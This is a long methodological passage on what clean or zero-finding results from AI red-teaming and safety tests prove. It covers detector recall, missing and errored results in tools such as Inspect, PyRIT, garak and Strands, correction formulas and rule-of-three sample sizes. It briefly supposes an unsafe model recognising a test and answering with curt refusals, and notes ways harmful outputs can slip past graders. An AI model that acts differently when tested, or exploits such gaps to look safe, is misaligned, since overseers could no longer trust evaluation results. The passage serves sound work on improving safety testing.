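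garak's documentation acknowledges that some users may care more about precision or recall, and its metrics file lists the two separately. The file also gives "pass precision", the share of replies passed by the detector that deserved to pass. This is closer to what the reader of a clean result wants to know, but it depends on how many harmful replies the labelled set contains. If the set has few of them, even a detector that passes everything will score well.

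Some of garak's labels come from people and others from a group of language models. If those models overlook the same kinds of harm as the detector, they will label the harmful outputs it misses as harmless, and its measured recall will be too high.

Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT takes a similar approach. According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), members of the company's red team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and replies. PyRIT reports accuracy and F1, among other measures, for detectors that give a true-or-false verdict. For detectors that rate harm on a scale, it reports the mean absolute error, the average distance between the detector's rating and the human one. Neither F1 nor mean absolute error shows whether a detector tends to understate harm or overstate it.

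PyRIT stores each set of scores under a code for the exact configuration, including the judging prompt, the language model and its temperature, and prints the scores beside the results of a test. This is useful because a tester who rewrites the judging prompt has in effect built a new detector, whose recall may differ.

### Reading a sample of the silent outputs

A tester can also look for misses directly by having people read a random sample of the outputs the detector didn't flag. Suppose a detector flags 20 outputs, all of them harmful, and passes 10,000. Reviewers read 300 of the passed outputs and find no harm. The detector may still have missed harmful outputs among the 9,700 that nobody read.

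If 1% of the passed outputs were harmful, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Reviewers who find no harmful outputs in such a sample can therefore be about 95% confident only that the harmful share is below 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut for calculating this limit the rule of three. If 1% of the 10,000 passed outputs are harmful, the detector missed 100 and caught 20, so its recall is 20 out of 120, or 17%.

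Reading more outputs narrows the range, but slowly:

| Silent outputs read, all harmless | Harmful outputs that could remain | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 42% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 71% |
| 6,400 | 2 | 91% |

The range is so wide because the detector flagged so few outputs. If it had correctly flagged 2,000, the same 300 readings would have shown that its recall was at least 95%.

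When the detector flags nothing, the audit can't give a useful lower limit for recall, but it can still give an upper limit on the number of harmful replies. If reviewers read 300 of the thousand replies the detector didn't flag in the original test and find them all harmless, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 8 of the thousand are harmful. This limit holds however bad the detector is, because it depends only on the reviewers' reading.

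Those people make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of harmful outputs, the limit of 100 in the larger example becomes 125, and recall could be as low as 14%. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can judge whether code would work may be unable to tell whether a historical claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, checked outputs that its detector had not flagged for its ranking of how well companies' models resist jailbreaks. The detector combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini and flags an output only if all three are high enough (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 outputs, both flagged and unflagged. In their final judgement, 246 were successful jailbreaks. The detector had missed 58 of these, so its recall was 76%.

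That figure depends on how the researchers chose the sample. All 246 jailbreaks came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for those two models the researchers picked about as many flagged outputs as silent ones. The labels imply that 58 of the 206 silent outputs (28%) were harmful. If the detector flagged only one output in ten in a full run, and 28% of the silent outputs were again harmful, its recall would be below 30%. To correct for the sampling, a tester should weight each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents.

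The labellers also reread the 84 outputs on which they and the detector had disagreed, without knowing either verdict. They changed their minds about 16 of the 74 apparent misses, and agreement rose from 86% to 89%. A blind second reading is good practice, but rereading only the disagreements can't lower agreement, and it can't reveal a harmful output that both the detector and the first reader had passed.

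The team read 100 random outputs from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely gave in to attacks. The first readers marked five of GPT-5.5's outputs as harmful, all of which the detector had missed. On the second reading, the labellers reclassified all five as harmless. That left no harmful outputs in either sample, but each model's harm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Correcting the rate for misses and false alarms

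Once a tester knows a detector's recall and false alarm rate, they can use them to correct the rate it reports. The standard method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for language models that act as detectors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates, which in the terms used here is

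true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate).

This is a rearranged version of the earlier formula for the attack success rate. For the weaker chatbot, it gives (5.9% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 5%, which is correct.

The formula helps little when the detector flags nothing. For the same detector, it gives (0 − 2%) ÷ 78%, or about −2.6%, which is impossible. Researchers often replace a negative answer with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. If the detector never raises false alarms, the formula gives zero whether the detector's recall is 90% or 5%.

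*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case of this problem outside safety testing. An automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. No correction could have recovered those defects from a reported rate of zero.

The cause was the software around the detector. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judging model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules and never used the notes. A tester who measured only how often the judging model noticed a problem would have greatly overestimated the complete system's recall.

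Even when the detector flags some cases, the correction can be unstable. If recall is 12% and the false alarm rate is 2%, the formula divides by their difference, 0.10, so a one-percentage-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

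The correction also assumes that the detector has the same error rates on every model, but the HarmBench classifier did not in the study by Wan and colleagues. Its labels gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. Pooling the two models' replies gives the classifier a recall of 56% and a false alarm rate of 0.6%. Applying those figures to both models gives corrected rates of 6.9% and 2.4%. The correction therefore widens the gap between the models from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, although the human labels show that they were about equally vulnerable.

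Fiedler found a worse case with exam questions. Applying the same correction to two models ranked the weaker one ahead of the stronger one, and the ranking appeared reliable. Fiedler recommends measuring the detector's errors separately for each model before assuming they match.

Another method, PPI++, starts with the rate that people find in a sample of the model's replies, then adjusts it according to how the detector's results on the full set differ from its results on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the detector was poor, but it needs new human labels for every model.

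For a very safe model, testers may be unable to measure the detector's recall, even with fresh labels. Timm and colleagues left the false negative rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 blank because the readers had found no harmful outputs for the detector to miss. They argue that misses don't affect their ranking, since the detector missed similar shares of the jailbreaks from Gemini 3.1 Pro (25%) and Grok 4.3 (23%). This gives some support for comparing those two models, but the models with clean results in the ranking were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody knows whether the detector would catch harmful replies written in their styles. A tester can use a recall figure from the models that failed, or run the detector on replies known to be harmful, as a positive control.

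## Crashed, blocked and unreadable results

Recall measures a detector's performance only on the replies it judges, and some attempts end without a usable verdict. The model's server may time out, a content filter may delete the reply, or the language model acting as the detector may refuse to discuss a topic such as nerve gas. Each of these attempts is a missing result.

Silence differs from a crashed, blocked or unreadable result because it means the detector ran and did not find the sign it checks for. If the software records both as 0, nobody can tell them apart afterwards.

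garak can keep them apart. For each output, a garak detector returns either a number from 0.0 to 1.0, where 0.0 means no hit, or None, the programming language Python's marker for "no value". According to garak's *Reporting*, the program counts the Nones separately and leaves them out of the number of outputs evaluated. In its breakdown by attack technique, a set of outputs that were all unscoreable appears as 0 out of 0 with no score, where a cruder program might print "100% passed". This works only if whoever wrote the detector made it return None, and not 0.0, for a reply it can't read.

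### Inspect's scoring policy

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has written more detailed rules for Inspect. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives a detector three ways to record what happened:

- It can return a verdict on the model's answer, which counts in the denominator of the final rate.
- It can raise an error if scoring breaks down, for instance because of a lost connection or a bug. The attempt gets no score and stays out of the denominator.
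- It can record the attempt as "unscored" if it ran but couldn't reach a verdict. Inspect stores this as NaN ("not a number") and also leaves it out.

Suppose a test has four attempts. One is judged correct, one is judged incorrect, one hits a scoring error, and one gets an unreadable reply from the grader, Inspect's term for a language model that judges answers. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1 in 2, because only two attempts have verdicts. If the error had instead occurred while the tested model was still working, the tester could have told Inspect to score the unfinished work. If that work counted as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1 in 3.

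If the tested model ignores the requested format and the detector can't find an answer, the attempt counts as incorrect, because following the format is part of the model's task. If the grader replies without giving a grade, the attempt is unscored, because the grader is part of the measuring equipment.

This rule makes the model look safer in a dangerous-capability test, as the earlier example of a garbled reply showed. A model that refuses also gets a zero. Inspect has a separate label for blank answers and refusals, but by default it converts them to zero too, and the label disappears when it averages repeated attempts.

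The rule also depends on whose output was unreadable, not on what caused the problem. A tested model can make the grader fail by writing something so harmful that the grader refuses to assess it, or so long that the grader stops following its instructions. Excluding those attempts then benefits the model that caused the failures.

A software update can change whether a grader's output counts as a verdict or a missing result. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records several changes to Inspect in August and September. Previously, if a grader ended with a letter that wasn't one of the options in its instructions, Inspect could use a grade mentioned earlier in the grader's reasoning. It could also score "CI" as correct, although C stands for correct and I for incorrect. Inspect now leaves both kinds of output unscored.

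The rule for combining a panel's grades changed too. The most common grade used to win, and the order of the graders settled ties. Now a grade needs the support of more than half the panel, and UK AISI does not lower that number when one grader's reply is unreadable. A tester who rescores July's replies with October's software may therefore get a different rate and a different number of scored attempts.

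### Defaults in other tools

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, includes software for red-teaming them. It labels each attack breached, defended or errored. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* describes an errored attack as one that can't show whether the defences held, because the target crashed, no detector could score the conversation, or the model playing the attacker refused to continue. The software leaves errored attacks out of the success rate and prints how many there were. In one sample report of six attacks, three are labelled breached, two defended and one errored, giving a success rate of 60%, or 3 out of 5.

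The underlying data also have a field called "passed", which is always true for an errored attack. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* tells users to read the "state" field instead. A script that counted "passed" would find three passes in the six attacks and report a success rate of 50%. If all six had errored, the script would report no breaches, although the software's summary would read "ERROR".

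Errors can also disappear when the software combines results. Strands tries each test case with several attack strategies and marks the case as an error only if every strategy errored. In the sample report, one case is marked "ok" after one strategy failed to breach the agent and the other errored. In an earlier sample, where both strategies ran, the second one breached the agent.

A refusal by the attacker model could easily be mistaken for a successful defence, because the target would answer harmlessly if the software sent it the refusal, as Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* explains. Strands therefore checks each message before sending it and stops the attack if the attacker has refused. It counts the attack as a breach if earlier messages had already succeeded, and as errored otherwise. Users may encounter these refusals early, because the toolkit's default model can decline to play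 the attacker, according to Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart*.

In Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, if a content filter has blocked a response, PyRIT's detector records a refusal without calling a language model. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* limits this to fully blocked responses. If the filter removed only part of the response, a language model scores the rest as usual.

Recording a full block as a refusal makes sense if customers will use the chatbot behind the same filter, since the attacker got nothing. It makes less sense if the developer also plans to release the model without the filter. The block is then a missing result, because the tester needs to know what the model wrote, or would have written if the prompt had reached it.

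PyRIT can also count an off-topic answer as a refusal. In Microsoft's example, the question is how renewable energy works and the reply is a recipe for guacamole. The detector records this as a refusal only if it has been given the objective, which it needs to identify the recipe as off topic.

In the earlier example of the weaker chatbot, the refusal detector counted 150 vague or off-topic replies as successful attacks. PyRIT's rule would reclassify the off-topic ones as refusals, which would make the attack success rate more accurate. But the chatbot didn't actually refuse those requests. If it gave an off-topic reply because a request was garbled, it might have complied with a clearer one.

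Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError*, a page of documentation for a model-training toolkit, describes another default. If the grader crashes or its reply is unreadable, the attempt counts as a failure and earns a reward of 0. That 0 makes the model look less safe if the test rewards safe behaviour, but safer if the test rewards solving a hacking puzzle.

| Tool | What happened | What the tool records | Treatment in the rate |
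|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The grader's reply was unreadable | Unscored | Left out |
| Inspect | The tested model ignored the answer format | Incorrect | Counted as a wrong answer |
| Strands | The target crashed or the attacker refused | Errored | Left out |
| PyRIT | A filter blocked the whole response | Refusal | Counted as a refusal |
| garak | The detector returned no value | None | Left out |
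| Thinking Machines' toolkit | The grader crashed or was unreadable | Reward of 0 | Counted as a failure |

### Three success rates from one test

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks, of which 20 succeed, 880 fail and 100 have missing results. The attack success rate depends on how the tester treats the missing results.

| Treatment of missing results | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
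| Count them as passes | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Drop them | 20 ÷ 900 | 2.2% |
| Count them as failures | 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12.0% |

If the detector judged the other 900 correctly, the true share of successful attacks is between 2.0% and 12.0%. Dropping the 100 missing results gives a figure near the bottom of that range because it treats them as having the same success rate as the rest, which would mean only about two successes.

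Suppose the detector found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts, with 900 failed attacks and 100 missing results. Counting the missing results as successful attacks gives a 10% attack success rate, while counting them as failed attacks or dropping them gives 0%. Those last two methods would still give 0% if 990 results were missing, so a reader who sees only "0%" can't tell whether the detector judged a thousand replies or ten.

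### When dropping results is misleading

Dropping missing results is fair if harmful and harmless replies are equally likely to go missing. A brief server failure during a randomly ordered test probably meets this condition. But if the tester ran the attacks one category at a time, the same failure might remove most of the bioweapons questions.

Grader refusals are more worrying, because a grader trained to avoid harmful material may refuse to assess the worst replies. Suppose 70 of the 1,000 replies were harmful, the grader refused to assess 50 of them, and timeouts removed 50 of the 930 harmless ones. That leaves 20 harmful replies and 880 harmless ones, as in the example. The tester would report a harmful rate of 2.2% when the true rate was 7%, even though the grader judged all 900 remaining replies correctly.

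Dropping blocked attacks can also exaggerate the danger. If a filter fully blocks 900 of 1,000 attacks and 20 of the other 100 succeed, leaving out the blocked attacks gives a success rate of 20%. For a customer-facing product with that filter, the right figure is 2%.

Rerunning the missing attempts can introduce the same bias. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if certain kinds of input cause errors, retries give those inputs extra chances to succeed. In a safety test, the model may get the extra chances. When a scoring error triggers a retry in Inspect, the software can rerun the whole attempt, so the tested model writes a new reply.

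Suppose a model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and the grader's server returns an error for 70% of the harmful replies and none of the harmless ones. If the software retries until every attack has a verdict, the recorded harm rate is

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) = 3.2%.

The final results would have no gaps, but the rate would leave out two-thirds of the harm. Inspect does save the errors that led to each retry, and UK AISI advises users to check whether retried attempts have different results from the others.

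### Fail-safe defaults

Counting every missing result as a failure would prevent missing results from making a model look safe. Computer security has a similar principle called "fail-safe defaults", under which a system denies access unless a rule specifically permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and credited the idea to E. Glaser.

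Their argument depends on which mistakes people notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access will probably lock out someone who should get in. That person complains, and the programmer fixes the rule. If the system instead admits everyone except those on a blocklist, a mistake may let in an intruder, who has no reason to report it.

This part of the argument applies well to safety tests. As with broken detectors, people are more likely to investigate an alarming number than a reassuring one. A developer who sees a result of 12%, for example, has good reason to look for the cause.

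The analogy is weaker in other respects. A login system has to let the user in or keep them out, while a tester can record that the result is missing. Denying access by mistake usually delays someone by a few minutes, but failing a safe model can do much more harm. People will also read a test result of 12% as an estimate of the share of attacks that succeeded, whereas they don't treat a denied login as evidence that the user is an intruder.

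Counting missing results as failures distorts comparisons. If two models were equally safe, the one with the less reliable server would look more dangerous. In a ranking of attacks, an attack that crashed the target every time would have a perfect success rate.

A tester can avoid these problems by applying the fail-safe default to the decision and not to the measurement. Missing results stay in the record as missing, and the model passes only if it would still pass with all of them counted as successful attacks. If 1,000 attacks produce 20 known successes and 100 missing results, the model passes at a 15% limit and fails at a 1% limit, whatever the missing replies contained. At a 5% limit, which allows 50 successes, the result is inconclusive. To pass the model, the tester would have to show that at least 70 of the 100 attacks with missing results failed.

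A general tolerance for errors can't replace this calculation. Inspect stops at the first error by default, but UK AISI's documentation uses a hacking test to show how to allow errors in up to 10% of attempts. That setting would accept 100 errors in 1,000 attacks, even if the decision depended on them. Unscored attempts aren't errors, so they wouldn't count towards the 10%.

### What to report about missing results

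*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple tasks, shows how to report missing results, although it measures reliability, not safety. It counts every attempt without an answer as a failure and lists the causes. Of 5,823 failed attempts by 18 models, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% hit the length limit and 0.1% were software errors.

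Kelly and colleagues then recalculated the scores with all the unanswered attempts counted as correct. Only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, so the choice of default hardly affects the ranking, though it matters more for some individual scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of attempts, but those refusals lowered its main score from 67.4% to 63.0%, because a model has to succeed 16 times in a row to get full credit for a group of tasks.

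A safety report should count individual attempts and give the numbers of attempts, verdicts and missing results, with the missing results broken down by cause. Inspect calculates its totals after combining repeated attempts, so with the default settings a task with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt appears as fully scored. In a test that looks for even one harmful reply, the unscored attempt could be the one that produced it.

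For the 100 missing results in the example, the breakdown might look like this:

| Cause | Attacks | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| The grader refused to assess the reply | 60 | Have people read the replies, which are still in the log |
| The model's server timed out | 30 | Run the attacks again and keep a record of the first attempts |
| The reply was blank | 10 | Find out whether a filter removed the text |

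If people read the 60 replies and find that 40 are harmful, the number of known successes rises from 20 to 60 and the number of missing results falls to 40. The possible success rate narrows from 2.0–12.0% to 6.0–10.0%, so the model now fails a 5% limit whatever the 40 missing results would have been. The report should give both ranges, how any single headline rate counts missing results by default, the software version, and the results of retried attacks separately from the rest.

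## What zero findings prove statistically

Suppose a test avoided all the problems described so far. Every attempt got a usable verdict, the tester measured the detector's recall, and the detector flagged nothing. Arithmetic partly determines what that zero proves, and medical statisticians worked out most of the arithmetic decades ago.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) objects to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. The word implies that the treatments work equally well, but many of these trials were too small to detect a real difference. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a reported calculation had put the number needed at 1,800. It had only a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. The investigators still concluded that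 the treatments were equally effective, even though their results were consistent with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

Mistaking a nonsignificant result for proof of no effect can lead to deaths. Only five of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack found a statistically significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognize the benefit because most of the individual trials seemed to show none.

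Taken literally, though, the maxim in Altman and Bland's title is wrong. If someone searches a small flat for an hour and finds no dog, that is very good evidence that there isn't one. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence, though often weak evidence. His analysis compares likelihoods. An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is.

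### How far silence should change the odds

For a safety test, the two hypotheses are that the model is unsafe and that it is safe. Let d be the whole-test detection rate, which is the chance that the full procedure flags an unsafe model, and let f be the chance that it flags a safe one. An unsafe model then produces silence with probability 1 − d and a safe model with probability 1 − f. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

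odds of unsafe after silence = odds of unsafe before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f).

Finding nothing is therefore evidence of safety whenever d is greater than f. Suppose a tester initially thinks a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, which is odds of 0.25, and the test would flag a safe model 5% of the time (f = 0.05). If the test would flag 90% of unsafe models (d = 0.90), finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 2.6%. If it would flag only 30% of them, the probability falls to 15.6%.

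| Chance that the test flags an unsafe model | Probability that the model is unsafe after silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 20.0% |
| 2% | 20.5% |

In the fourth row, the test is as likely to flag a safe model as an unsafe one, so finding nothing is no evidence that the model is safe. The trial with 100 patients was probably just as uninformative. At the usual significance threshold, a trial has about a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and this one also had a 5% chance of detecting a real difference.

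The case in the last row is odd but possible. An unsafe model that recognised the test might give only curt refusals, while a safe, more talkative model might occasionally set off a false alarm. Zero findings would then be slight evidence that a model is unsafe.

Both d and f describe the whole test, not single replies. The detector in the earlier example, with its 2% false alarm rate, would almost certainly flag something in a thousand replies from a safe model. To get f down to 5%, the tester would need to have people check the flags or tolerate some number of them. Estimating d is harder than estimating recall because d also depends on the inputs and on how the model behaves under test.

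The 20% is invented, and people will disagree about such figures. They can still agree on how much a null result lowers the odds, because that ratio doesn't depend on the starting estimate. A null result divides the odds by 9.5 if the detection rate is 90%, but by less than 1.4 if the rate is 30%.

Running several weak tests can make up for their weakness if the tests are independent. If eight independent tests that each catch 30% of unsafe models all find nothing, that is slightly stronger evidence of safety than finding nothing with one test that catches 90%. But eight sets of English prompts scored by the same detector are far from independent. If the first set missed the danger because the detector can't recognise it, the other seven will miss it too.

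### The rule of three

So far the model has been either safe or unsafe. Testers often want a limit on how frequently it produces harm instead, and the rule of three, already used for samples of silent outputs, provides one. If each attempt independently produces harm with probability p, and the detector never misses, the chance of a clean result in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean result becomes. The usual limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

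(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised the rule among doctors in a 1983 paper titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The approximation is close even in small samples. For 20 attempts, it gives 15%, while the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths. None of the published series they examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule of three, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare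 keyhole surgery the method of choice based on a single series.

For AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result puts the 95% upper limit on the model's harm rate at 0.57%, or about one harmful reply in 174. A model with a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. This does not mean the model's rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

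### Adding recall to the rule

If the detector has recall r and raises no false alarms, an attempt sets it off with probability p × r. Replacing p with p × r in the derivation gives

95% upper limit ≈ 3/(n × r).

The first Llama Guard had a recall of 39% in the comparison by Chao and colleagues. With that detector, finding nothing on 520 prompts is consistent with a harm rate of about 1.5%.

| Recall | Upper limit after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a limit of 0.57% |
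|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57% | 520 |
| 90% | 0.64% | about 580 |
| 39% | 1.5% | about 1,330 |
| 17% | 3.4% | about 3,060 |

A detector with zero recall would find nothing even if the true harm rate were 100%. So a result of "0 out of 520" sets no upper limit on the harm rate unless the tester has measured recall.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built the same adjustment into a formal test for certifying a model. The test assumes that the harm rate is at or above the permitted limit, and certifies the model only if the data make that implausible. Because the detector is imperfect, they convert the limit on harmful replies into a limit on flagged ones, using the earlier formula for the attack success rate. With no false alarms, the limit on flags is recall × the limit on harm, so zero flags in n prompts again gives an upper limit of 3/(n × r) on the harm rate. They estimate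 recall from a small set of human labels, then tighten the threshold to allow for error in that estimate. The tightening can matter a good deal. Llama Guard's 39% recall was estimated from 110 harmful replies, and that sample is also compatible with a true recall of 31%, which would make the upper limit on the harm rate 1.9% after 520 prompts with no flags.

### Upper limits and best guesses

An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the 95% limit in later calculations to be on the safe side may lead to worse decisions.

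Suppose a developer can keep an old model, whose harm rate over long use is 0.3%, or replace it with a new one in which no harm was detected on 520 test prompts. Treating the upper limit of 0.57% as the new model's harm rate would favour the old one. But if the developer had considered every possible harm rate equally likely before the test, the expected rate after it would be 1 in 522, or 0.19%, and the new model would look safer.

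The expected rate depends on the starting belief. Replacing "every rate equally likely" with the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, cuts it by about half, to 0.10%. The paper recommends being candid instead of conservative, and building the starting belief from what people know, such as how similar models have performed. This is sensible for a developer choosing between two of its own models. A regulator has more reason to prefer the rule of three, because the people with the most relevant knowledge usually work for the company that wants to release the model.

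### Kaur's two theorems and the prompts they require

Kaur works with odds too, but asks how many clean prompts it takes to change them by a given factor. The comparison is between a harm rate p and half of p, since a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. "Safe" in this calculation therefore means "half as harmful", not harmless. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

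[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n.

With 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, a clean result divides the odds by nearly 14. With a rate of 0.1%, it divides them by only 1.3, which is weak evidence. Clean results are less informative for rarer harms because they become likely whether or not the harm exists.

Both theorems follow from this expression. Suppose a tester can afford at most N independent prompts and wants a clean result to divide the odds by at least K. The dividing line is a harm rate of roughly

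2 × ln(K) ÷ N.

Under the first theorem, some feasible number of clean prompts is enough for harm rates above that line, and the tester can calculate that number before running anything. Under the second, no feasible number is enough for rates below the line, however varied the prompts are. If the tester can run at most 100,000 prompts and requires only that the odds halve, the line is at about 1.4 harmful replies in 100,000.

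Kaur's sample sizes for four harm rates are as follows.

| What a clean result should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of passing a model with this harm rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

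The second row restates the rule of three. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first three rows at a harm rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%. At the lower rate, a model would give no harmful replies to AdvBench 59% of the time, and none to StrongREJECT's 313 requests 73% of the time.

Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few real ones. A tester who already knew the harm rate would not need the table, but one who doesn't can treat the rate at the top of each column as the lowest they would consider unacceptable. Choosing that rate is a decision about risk and requires no measurement. Used this way, the table works like the sample-size calculation for a drug trial.

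The rates in the table count only harm that the detector recognises. If a model's true harm rate is 1% and recall is 39%, the detected rate is 0.39%, and the test needs about 770 prompts instead of the 299 in the second row. A better detector can therefore bring a harm back above the dividing line without more prompts.

Choosing half the harm rate as the alternative also increases the number of clean prompts required. To divide the odds of a 1% harm rate by 10, a tester needs 458 clean prompts, compared with 230 if the alternative were a model that never produced harm.

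Comparing two models takes far more prompts than setting a limit for one. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%. A developer who announces "no significant difference" between an old model and a new one on AdvBench repeats the mistake Altman and Bland described.

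### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur also compares a clean result with a result in which exactly one prompt produced harm. The two are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.7 ÷ n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above this rate the clean result is stronger evidence, so Kaur argues that a clean result can outweigh a single reproduced failure.

This is easy to misread. At a harm rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five harmful replies from 520 prompts, and between two and three at half that rate. Finding only one is less than either hypothesis predicts, so it also points to the lower rate. Converted from Kaur's figures into odds, the comparison looks like this:

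| Higher rate (the alternative is half of it) | No harmful replies in 520 | One harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

A single failure counts against the model only when the rate is below about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. The clean result outweighs such a failure only when the rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, both results count in the model's favor, the clean one more strongly.

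The comparison also concerns harm rates, but for the worst harms people may care more about whether the model can produce them at all, which Kaur treats as a separate question. One reproduced recipe for a nerve agent is nearly conclusive evidence that the model can, while clean replies, however many, are almost no evidence that it can't.

### Related prompts and repeated replies

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but authors of test sets often write a few dozen templates and fill them in many times. If a model refuses one request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse the same request with a different bank's name in it. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect,

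design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 and the rule of three gives a limit of 2% instead of 0.57%.

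Kaur calls this a rough guide, since the design effect corrects a variance and was never meant for counts of zero, and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly. Under both methods, related prompts make a clean result more likely at any given harm rate, so ignoring the relationship always makes the tested model look safer. A tester who has found nothing also can't estimate ρ from the run, because every family had the same result, so the estimate has to come from another tested model that did fail.

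Sampling several replies to each prompt raises a similar problem. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful reply. But users receive individual replies, and the published numbers aren't enough to calculate what share of those are harmful.

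Sampling many replies to each prompt can still reveal harm that one reply per prompt would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on StrongREJECT's 313 requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply to each. When it gave 10,000 sampled replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

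With so many samples, even rare false alarms matter. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. Angell and colleagues used a scoring model from the StrongREJECT project. Schwinn and colleagues found that most flags from such a model were wrong, although they used a lower cut-off and studied outputs from jailbreak attacks. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were much rarer than one in 10,000 on its replies, but the 74% for Llama may still be too high.

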